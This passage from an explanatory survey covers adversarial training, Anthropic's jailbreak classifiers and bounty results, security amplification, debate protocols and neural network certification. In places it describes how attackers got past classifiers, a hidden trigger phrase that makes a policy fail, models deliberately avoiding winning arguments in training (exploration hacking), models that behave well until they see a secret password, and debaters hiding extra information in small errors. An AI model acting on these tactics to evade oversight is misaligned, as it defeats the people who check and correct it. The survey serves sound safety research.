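A doubling would be valuable if developers could repeat it, since twenty doublings would turn 13 minutes into about 26 years. But as one reader pointed out, the first doubling probably takes much less effort than the later ones, and the experiment did not show that a second was possible.

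Redwood later said that its first announcement had been too positive. Using the tools, one of the researchers took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to accept the passage.

The classifier had also learned little from the adversarial examples. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it let through more than 99% of the tool-assisted examples held back from training, even though most such examples described injuries. Redwood suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of the contractors' edits, without becoming more robust to other attacks.

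The researchers thought several of their choices could explain the weak result. The contractors had mostly written borderline cases, so the classifier was trained on few blatant ones. The researchers had also retrained it only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. The classifier, at about 300 million parameters, was also too small to learn much from a few thousand examples. So the researchers did not regard the project as good evidence that adversarial training fails.

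Redwood's researchers also wished they had chosen a different task. A classifier can miss an injury simply because it misunderstood the sentence, which is a benign failure. A larger model would make fewer of these mistakes, but that improvement would reveal little about alignment. They concluded that future experiments should use catastrophes that only a capable model could cause, since a model with the right incentives can simply not cause them.

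### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has since applied a similar design to a harder problem. Its Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations with a language model to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are mainly meant to block the *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that gets past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. The experiments measure how much work it takes to find a bad input, but they do not test whether a model would turn against its users, because the attacker is a user who wants forbidden information.

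In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They had a language model write requests and answers of each kind, then varied these by translating, paraphrasing and adding known jailbreaking techniques. They also had a model invent further attacks. They trained two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

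In the first test, people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. None got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a bug in the surrounding software kept sending text briefly after the classifier had flagged it. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

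A more practical version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It increased the computation required by 23.7% and refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a week-long public test of this version, in which 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to break it. No one got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

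Anthropic noted that the demonstration made attacks easier in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to count, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal service it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix the weaknesses those users found.

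Cunningham and colleagues traced some of the remaining weaknesses to the use of separate classifiers for requests and answers, because an answer can look harmless without the request. They replaced the pair with an "exchange" classifier that checks the two together. Attackers found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often, but the new classifier used 50% more compute.

To reduce the cost, the researchers put a cheap screen in front. In the final design this is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the protected model's activations as it writes. The probe costs almost nothing to run because the model produces those activations anyway. It sends about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

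final score = 0.55 · (probe's score) + 0.45 · (classifier's score).

The probe and the classifier work well together because they tend to make different mistakes. In tests on recorded jailbreak attempts, combining the probe with a classifier let fewer attacks through than combining two classifiers did.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

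| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Refusals in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The savings in computation are large. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the computation for one of its models. The evidence for greater resistance is weaker, because the last row is based on a single vulnerability, which attackers found in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. At the rate in the first row, attackers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in that many attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The four systems also protected different models, and the researchers changed the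 questions and rewards between tests.

Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems, but experts outside the programme found some for the third system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Getting past a defence can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two of the attacks on the older classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. Cunningham and colleagues found this only partly reassuring, because the large difference between the two reduced scores suggests that attackers could find methods that harm the model's performance less.

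Anthropic also relied on classifiers when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, this time largely to prevent cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when the safeguards block a request, a less capable model answers instead, which happened in under 5% of sessions on average. According to SC Media, a public reward programme drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two jailbreaks that worked only on particular tasks, and outside testers found a handful more. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief early test, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anthropic conceded that preventing every jailbreak is probably impossible, and aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that they could be caught before anyone used them widely.

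One jailbreak of Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. This shows that Anthropic could fix a known weakness, but not how well the classifier would resist an attacker who had studied it. Adaptive attackers have broken many defences that stopped known attacks.

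The company can also make the classifiers stricter, which blocks more harmless requests but lets fewer dangerous ones through. Anthropic calls the blocked but mostly harmless requests a safety margin, and made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It chose a wide margin again for Fable 5.1, and as of September 2026 it had found no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical" severity, the highest of five levels on its draft scale.

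Slowing attacks down helps most when attackers have to develop them on the guarded system, where the developer can watch. An attacker with a copy of the model and its classifiers could search for attacks in private, limited only by computing power.

### Reliability amplification

Adversarial training changes a model's weights, whereas amplification changes how people use the model. Christiano distinguished two problems that amplification might solve. A model may occasionally fail by chance on an input it usually handles well, or it may fail regularly on certain rare inputs.

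Reliability amplification deals with chance failures. The simplest version runs the model three times on the same input and takes the majority answer. If each run fails independently with probability p, the vote fails when at least two runs do, which has probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

For p = 10% this is 2.8%. Taking the majority of three such votes lowers it again, and so on:

| Runs of the model | Failure rate, starting from 10% | Failure rate, starting from 60% |
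|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 64.8% |
| 9 | 0.23% | 71.6% |
| 27 | 0.0016% | 80.3% |

In the middle column, each tripling of the runs roughly squares the failure rate, apart from a factor of three, so a modest number of runs can make chance failures very rare. But the runs have to fail independently, and their answers have to be comparable. Two good essays on the same subject will not match word for word, so voting on long answers requires some way to decide which ones agree.

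The right-hand column shows that when the model is more likely than not to fail on an input, voting makes failure more certain, because most runs are wrong. An adversary who chooses the input can look for these cases, so voting has to be combined with some way of making them harder to find.

### Security amplification

In an October 2016 essay, Christiano called this second task security amplification. It uses a policy A, meaning any rule or system that turns inputs into actions, to build a new policy A⁺ that is much harder to attack. A⁺ can be far slower than A, perhaps taking a day to respond when A takes a second.

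The policy Christiano had in mind was human judgement. People can behave surprisingly badly when they face trickery, threats or very strange situations. A model trained to imitate people or win their approval will inherit these weaknesses.

His plan was to alternate two steps. Security amplification would make the policy slower and safer, and then distillation would train a fast model to behave like the slow policy. The fast model would be the starting point for the next round. Without distillation, the computation required would grow exponentially. If each round needed 100 calls to the previous policy, five rounds would need ten billion calls to the original policy.

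The plan works only if each round multiplies the difficulty of an attack. Suppose finding a bad input for the first policy takes an hour. After 20 rounds, it would take about 120 years if each round doubled the time, but only 21 hours if each round added an hour. Christiano also required the first policy to be reasonably secure. He thought people would meet this requirement under conditions chosen so that other people could not reliably exploit them.

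### Meta-execution and the magic phrase

Christiano proposed amplifying security through *meta-execution*, in which no single worker sees the whole input. Each worker, either a person or a copy of the policy, handles one small piece of the task. Workers can refer to pieces they have not seen, and can ask the workers who have seen those pieces about them.

Suppose the policy fails badly whenever the phrase "not playing solitaire" appears in its input or even in its own reasoning, and nobody knows this. No one can then watch for the phrase, and an attacker who discovers it could defeat an ordinary system by typing it.

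In meta-execution, the worker who handles the sentence receives only a list of references to its words. Each reference leads to another worker who has seen that one word. The first worker asks about the words' roles and learns that the sentence denies that someone is doing a certain activity. Another worker knows that the activity is playing a game, and a third knows which game. Together they can interpret the sentence and act on it without any of them seeing the phrase.

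A worker could still produce the phrase in a message to a colleague. Christiano suggested that workers vary their wording at random and treat the input with suspicion, so that an attacker could not easily steer them to one exact phrase. The attacker would then have to create a situation in which workers were likely to say the phrase on their own, which should be much harder than typing it. If the phrase occasionally came up by chance, majority voting could correct the resulting errors, because the failure rate on any given input would be low.

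This would not help if the trigger were a common phrase. If "one more" makes the policy fail, the workers will trigger the failure constantly. In Christiano's terms, such a policy is not secure enough to begin with.

### Unreasonably compelling arguments

Splitting up words does not protect against a bad argument that people find convincing. An intelligence more capable than humans might be able to construct arguments that persuade people of almost anything, and at some point somebody has to decide whether an argument is sound.

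Meta-execution would split up that decision too. A worker would ask whether conclusion x follows from premises a and b, where x, a and b are references to parts of the argument. The worker would use the record of such answers to decide whether to believe the argument, instead of reading all of it and relying on intuition.

An attacker could still succeed in two ways. One step might be persuasive but wrong, in which case another round could split it into smaller steps. Or every answer in the record might look reasonable, but the record as a whole could lead the worker to the wrong conclusion.

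A further round could then examine the record, but an argument might persuade people at first, again when they review how they came to believe it, and again when they review that review. If such an argument exists, no number of rounds can make an attack harder than finding it. Christiano was unsure whether to call this a vulnerability, because a person who remains convinced after so much scrutiny may be convinced for good reasons. That is somewhat reassuring if careful scrutiny tends to expose bad arguments, but much less so if people have a blind spot that affects every level of review in the same way.

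Some judgements may be impossible to split into smaller ones, because people often answer a question by intuition and can't say how they reached the answer. Workers could ask the same question in many variations and treat each intuitive answer as only one piece of evidence. This would not reveal the error if the intuition is wrong in every variation.

### The objection to meta-execution

One reader of Christiano's essay thought that such approaches amount to building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and doubted that the bureaucracy would necessarily behave well. Even if every worker is protected from the original input, the workers together still turn inputs into actions. An attacker can therefore search for an input that makes their combined answer disastrous, even though each worker handles its own piece sensibly.

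Security amplification may still be possible despite this objection, because the combined system might be much harder to attack than a single worker. But the examples do not establish that it is, because they show only how meta-execution blocks one route of attack, and a security claim has to cover the routes an attacker would use instead. Christiano described the argument as vague and intuitive, and expected that even if meta-execution improved security, it would be hard to tell. He suggested having people carry out meta-execution to see whether they could make good decisions on adversarial inputs without ever encountering an idea chosen by an attacker.

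He later added a note to the essay saying that meta-execution alone clearly cannot work, though he still found the basic approach to security amplification plausible. The idea has attracted little attention since. One reader who searched the forum LessWrong for both terms found only one passing reference in three years.

Even a successful method would remove only the vulnerabilities that come from the initial people or policy. Distillation can introduce new ones, because a model that learns to copy a secure system may copy it badly on rare inputs. The model may also be unable to represent a secure policy, however well it is trained. Christiano left these problems to other techniques.

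Security amplification also would not protect the overseer from the model being trained. Each round of distillation needs an overseer who can judge what the new model is doing, and a model that learns to fool the overseer could corrupt the policy that the next round starts from. The plan's first step searches only for weaknesses in human judgement, so it would also miss a secret password that a model acquired during training.

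## Debate: proving that a dishonest model cannot win

An overseer who cannot judge an AI's answer unaided could have a second AI argue against it. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, and training rewards the model the judge picks. Lying is a losing strategy if an honest debater can always win, and researchers have proved theorems to this effect about the rules of debate. The theorems apply to the training method rather than a finished network, and the strongest hold whatever the dishonest debater says.

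### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the basic game. Two agents state their answers to a question, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which agent was more truthful and useful. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point in dispute, without comparing every destination.

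The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical question whose answer could differ between settings. Their first test used a program as the judge, which guessed handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal.

The theory comes from interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier of some claim. Such a proof must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false one except with small probability. Debate adds a second prover who argues the other side. If H(q, x, y) = 1 means that the judge sides with Alice on question q after she says x and Bob replies y, then Alice can win a two-statement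 debate exactly when

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" and lets the same judge settle harder questions. With perfect players, a judge who works in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length) can decide any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponential time.

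A single prover can already achieve this for ordinary computations. But the classical proof needs a full mathematical description of the computation, and some steps in alignment consist of asking a person. Theorists represent the person as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that the single-prover theorem fails for computations that consult an arbitrary oracle, while the debate theorem still holds.

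### Checking a long computation one step at a time

A debate about counting primes shows how a weak judge can check a long computation. There are six primes from 1 to 16, but Alice claims there are seven. In each round she splits the disputed range in half and gives a count for each half, and Bob picks the half whose count he says is wrong.

| Round | Alice's claim | Her counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
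|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 primes in 1–16 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 2 | 3 primes in 9–16 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 9–12 |
| 3 | 2 primes in 9–12 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 9–10 |
| 4 | 1 prime in 9–10 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up to the claim above it, and then checks whether 9 is prime. This takes four additions and one test, instead of 16 tests. For 2ⁿ numbers the judge needs n additions and one test, so a range of about a million takes 20 additions and a range of about a trillion takes 40. Alice cannot hide a false total, because if two counts add up to a wrong total, at least one of them must be wrong too. If she had told the truth, Bob would have had no false count to pursue.

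With cross-examination, the judge reads even less. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits the judge must read when the computation is a circuit of two-input logic gates. For a circuit of 2²⁰ gates, the judge reads 23 bits, of which 20 identify the gate Bob chose and three give its output and two inputs. They also prove that, for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits need only grow with the logarithm of the question's length. This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and it doesn't measure how hard each judgement is.

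### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob could beat Alice because he knew which half of her count was wrong. But a debater with limited computing power may know an argument is wrong without being able to say where.

Suppose Alice claims that a 2,048-bit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Quick tests can show that it is not prime, but no known method finds the factors in a reasonable time. Alice says that there is no factor in the lower half of the possible range, and none in the upper half. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but has to guess which. Each correct guess only halves the range, so he would have to guess correctly about a thousand times in a row to reach a factor.

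This is an obfuscated argument. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that such arguments came up when people debated physics questions. They had no remedy for them, though they had found ways to deal with several other dishonest tactics. For example, to stop debaters from changing what they meant partway through, they saved a copy of the debater at each statement and let the opponent question it.

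They also described how to construct such an argument. The dishonest debater finds a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, but has about even odds of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then repeats this with many other subclaims. Some of them are likely to be false, but even the dishonest debater doesn't know which.

To the judge, this looks much like a long, complicated honest argument. If one step in 10,000 is wrong, a judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. The judge could refuse to trust any argument that a few hidden errors would overturn, but would then reject many honest ones. In the physics debates, honest arguments could run to dozens of steps, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to reach the right verdict.

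Barnes and Christiano did not think the factoring example would be a serious problem, because Bob could explain that factoring is hard, so failing to find a factor proves little. They saw no such reply to the physics arguments. They concluded that debate may be able to verify only arguments that are small compared with the computation used in training, or robust enough to survive a few errors.

### Doubly-efficient debate

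Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoided obfuscation by making Alice write out the whole argument. She carries out a computation of T steps, and in some of them she predicts how a person would judge something. Bob can check every step with about as much work as Alice did, and the judge looks only at the step he disputes.

The honest side provably always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater's work grows only as T log T, and the number of human judgements stays constant. This holds for every question the computation can answer, so it is a worst-case guarantee over both questions and opponents.

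People do not always agree, so a second theorem treats each human answer as random. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study because of a flaw. She must state the probability that a person would see the flaw, say 75%. If Bob objects, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them see the flaw.

This theorem requires a limit on how sensitive the result is to small changes in human judgement. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must change by less than Kδ, for some number K. The honest side then wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate can raise that probability. The judge needs on the order of K² human answers. If small changes add up over all T steps of the computation, K can be as large as T, so the debate could need on the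 order of T² human answers, which is more than the number of steps.

A constant number of human answers can still be large. With the figures in the 2023 protocol, settling one objection takes about 20 million answers when K is 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used a computer to check a version of this theorem with different constants. The check confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true of real people and models.

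One of those assumptions is that Alice can write out a full argument in steps that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that she may be unable to, because the version of a computation that people can check may be far too long to produce, even if the AI's own version is short. A model that writes code, for instance, would have to document why every part of its code works. Without the full argument, the debaters must again explore one branch at a time, which brings back obfuscation.

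### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed what the second debater has to do. Bob no longer needs to find the flaw. He only has to state how likely each claim is to be true:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the claim under discussion into q subclaims.
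3. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. Alice is paid if she has correctly said whether Bob's earlier estimate was too high or too low compared with what his new ones imply.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it, through d levels in all.
6. At the bottom, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

If Bob first called a claim 70% likely but his estimates for the subclaims imply 50%, Alice can earn a reward proportional to the 20-point difference, and Bob loses the same amount. Rewards grow from one level to the next, so Bob cannot profit by lying early and telling the truth later.

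Suppose Alice presents ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This is consistent with his view that the main claim is false, and it gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 with probability 0.9 and loses 0.9 with probability 0.1. Her average gain is zero, so obfuscation no longer gives her an advantage.

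An honest Alice needs an argument that does not depend too precisely on any of its parts. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose a drug worked in two-thirds of its studies, and the claim is that it worked in most of them. It would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies to overturn this conclusion, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. If a conclusion depends on all q of its subclaims being true, ρ equals q, its highest possible value.

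The main theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness.** If Alice can correctly answer every subclaim in a ρ-stable argument, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any Bob, however powerful.
- **Soundness.** Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average reward to at most (the fraction of questions she answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

Here η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation. Suppose stable, answerable arguments exist for nearly all the questions. Then in every approximate equilibrium where Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as he can, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. The value of ε sets how close training must come to equilibrium and how rare the exceptions must be.

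If stability fails, the protocol becomes less useful because an honest Alice may lose, but it remains safe in the theorem's sense because a dishonest Alice still cannot profit on average. It rejects both honest but fragile arguments and dishonest ones, so it does not solve the original problem of telling them apart. Instability can also greatly increase the number of debates needed to get a useful training signal, which is about ρᵈ, ignoring constants. With ten levels and four subclaims at each, that means about a thousand debates if ρ is 2 and about a million if ρ is 4.

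Soundness also depends on Bob's computing power. The bound on his work contains a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten. His strategy must call Alice's, so he may not be able to defend himself against a much stronger model that he cannot consult. The theorem proves that a suitable Bob exists, but the proof's procedure for constructing him requires the true answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds him.

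The guarantee is also weaker than that of doubly-efficient debate because it covers only the average over a distribution of questions. If ε is 0.1%, Alice could still be wrong on almost 5,000 questions in a million, and those could be the most dangerous ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues believe some limitation like this is unavoidable, but have not proved it.

An earlier version of the theorem was also wrong. It defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others, whereas the corrected version uses each subclaim's probability on its own. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper is dated July 2026. Wei Dai had worried about relying on proofs for this reason.

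### Doing without a truthful opponent

Debate theorems guarantee a correct verdict if at least one debater plays honestly. Chen and colleagues object that it may be unrealistic to assume this, or to assume that the debaters are equally able. They designed proofs with a single, untrusted prover for *robust* computations, whose result stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change.

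Robustness makes spot checks effective because a prover defending a false result has to falsify more than a fraction ε of the answers. If ε is 5%, a judge who checks 60 answers at random has at least a 95% chance of finding a false one. The prover must also commit to its answers before it learns which ones the judge will check, and show that the rest of the computation follows from them.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, made such proofs more efficient by relying on a developer's ability to save and restore an AI's state. The verifier asks one question, rewinds the prover, and asks another, so the prover cannot adjust its second answer to fit the first. In their experiment, a digit classifier like the one in the 2018 test stood in for human judgement. The verifier needed about 76 of the classifier's answers to check computations that used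 up to 67 million, with at most a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a wrong result.

Rewinding fails if the prover can store notes where the verifier does not reset them. These proofs also exclude arguments in which one wrong answer changes the conclusion, much as the stability requirement does in prover–estimator debate. Some restriction of this kind is necessary, because other theorists have proved that no efficient single-prover system works for every computation with an oracle. The limits on single provers may sometimes apply to debate too. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves that any debate with an efficient honest opponent can be replaced by a single-prover protocol with the same guarantees, and uses this to extend a limit on keeping the prover's information private.

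### From a theorem to a safety case

A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system will be safe where its developer plans to use it. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, worked out what a developer would need to add to a debate theorem to make a safety case. Their example is a slightly superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. It works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sends out a paper, and then the developers reset the data centre.

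The case rests on four claims:

| Claim | Contribution from theory | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate equilibrium | A proof that efficient debaters can play at equilibrium | Signs that training has converged, and that the model did not avoid strategies that would have earned more |
| At equilibrium, the AI makes few errors | A proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as judging every branch of the argument | Trials of human judges, and evidence that real arguments are stable |
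| The error rate stays low in use | Bounds on the total harm under continued training | Checks that retraining is frequent enough and reaches every copy |
| The remaining errors cannot cause a disaster | A calculation of how many bad actions are likely in one run | Expert analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take |

The first claim has the largest gap. A model might engage in exploration hacking, which means deliberately avoiding a winning argument so that training cannot reinforce it. The equilibrium theorem does not apply to a model that never reaches equilibrium, and Buhl and colleagues know of no reliable way to rule this out. One of their ideas is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence against exploration hacking.

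Experiments so far support only part of the second claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises studies from 2023 and 2024 with human and AI judges. Judges were more accurate with two debaters than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. But according to Buhl and colleagues, the clear gains came when debaters had information that the judge lacked, such as the text of a story, and had not carried over to settings where this information gap was smaller or absent. Those settings are closer to supervising an AI that is more intelligent than its judge but not better informed.

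Buhl and colleagues do not think the argument is strong with current techniques, and they left the evidence for stability blank. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for justifying a system after developers have built it, whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life. This criticism applies less to Buhl and colleagues' sketch than to most, because the sketch starts with the training method and includes retraining during use.

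### Errors the theorems do not cover

The theorems define the right answer as what people would say. Random mistakes in people's answers tend to average out over training, but systematic ones do not. If people consistently believe optimistic claims about new safety methods, a debater can beat an honest opponent by steering the argument towards such claims. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish. They suggest better tools for judges and rules that let debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased.

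A debater can also use true statements for its own ends. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies the doubly-efficient protocol, which has to tolerate small errors in Alice's probabilities. Alice can arrange these errors to convey information unrelated to the question, while the judge still reaches the correct verdict. Each round may reveal very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for errors that persist over many rounds, which limits this tactic but gives the judge more work.

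The guarantees also apply only to the debate, and a model may behave differently elsewhere. A model could debate honestly throughout training and still turn against its users when it sees a secret password. Buhl and colleagues propose to keep debating and retraining while the model is in use. That works only if the model cannot do serious damage before it is next retrained, which they do not expect to be true of the most dangerous systems. For those, they suggest debating each action before the model takes it, but they think this would solve only part of the problem.

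## Proving that a trained model has no bad input

Theorems about debate describe what a training method rewards. After training, a developer also wants to know how the resulting network behaves with its weights fixed. A certificate is a proof that such a network behaves acceptably on every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried.

Write f for the network, X for the set of allowed inputs and ψ for the property that its outputs should have. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, define verification as deciding whether

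for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) is true.

An attacker's search, such as the one used in adversarial training, gives only a lower bound on the maximum loss. A verifier computes an upper bound that holds over all of X. If the upper bound is low enough, no attacker can succeed within X, even with unlimited computing power.

### Reasoning about ranges

A verifier can cover infinitely many inputs because it works with ranges of numbers. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. The network computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and outputs z = y₁ + y₂.

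Suppose the developer wants to prove that z never exceeds 3. The simplest method bounds y₁ and y₂ between −2 and 2, then adds these bounds, which gives a range of −4 to 4 for z. That range is too loose to prove the property. The property is still true, because x₂ cancels out, so z equals 2x₁ and never exceeds 2. The range is too loose because the method treats y₁ and y₂ as independent, when they cannot both be 2.

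Such methods are sound, meaning they never certify a false property, but incomplete, meaning they may fail to certify a true one (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019, *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*).

A verifier can get tighter bounds by writing each one as a formula in the original inputs, so that x₂ cancels. It can also cut the square of possible inputs into four smaller squares and repeat the simple calculation on each. The highest bound it then gets for z is 3, which proves the property.

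Splitting can require a lot of computation in real networks. Many are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If the verifier can determine which units receive positive numbers, the rest of the calculation is simple. If k units could receive either positive or negative numbers, it may have to consider up to 2ᵏ cases. For 300 units, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

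### How large a network anyone can verify

An annual competition compares the best verification tools. Its 2026 main track had 3,373 problems, each pairing a network with a property to prove or refute (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the problems, proving 1,982 of the properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

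The largest network in the 2026 contest was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It was also the largest in the 2025 contest, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It accounted for only 18 of the 2026 problems, and some of those let the attacker change just one pixel.

Language models use an architecture called the transformer, which is harder to verify. The competition's benchmark for image-recognising transformers used deliberately shallow and narrow networks with at most 76,000 parameters, whereas GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion.

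*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends certificates to language models about the size of GPT-2, a 2019 model, but each certificate covers only a small neighbourhood of inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) still describes certifying language models as a fundamental challenge.

Memory is one practical limit on these proofs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread a network's weights over two processors and cut peak memory use by 34–39% on some wide networks without changing the bounds. Spreading the calculation as well saved more memory but made the bounds for deeper networks far too loose to be useful.

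Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One of the competition's benchmarks includes networks trained in this way to recognise ten kinds of object in small photographs. For attacks that change each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 levels, the standard network labels 57% of unaltered images correctly, and the verifier can certify only 35%.

A certificate's reliability also depends on the program that issued it. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, and one from the winner. They hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof when it certifies a property.

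The tools have become much easier to build. Two researchers used Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to build the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months. It settled 3,108 of the problems, only 56 fewer than the winner.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify networks of any size because it uses only their outputs. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the strongest possible guarantee for the basic version of the method.

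The method turns any classifier f into a new classifier g:

1. Take the input x and add random noise to every pixel, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Ask f to classify the noisy copy.
3. Repeat this many times, and return the class that f chose most often.

Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common class, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of any other class. Then g provably returns the same class for every input whose distance from x is less than

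R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives about 2.33 for 0.99 and about −2.33 for 0.01. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, then R = 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values, which range from 0 to 1.

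The guarantee works because noise blurs the difference between an image and a slightly altered version of it. If an attacker changes x by δ, the noisy copies of the altered image come from nearly the same distribution as before. The attacker does best if f makes all its errors on the side towards which δ moves the image. Even then, f gives a noisy copy the original class with probability at least

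Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and Φ converts positions back into probabilities. In the example, a change of size 0.5 can lower this probability from 99% to 91%. A change of size 1.16 can lower it to 50%, at which point another class could win.
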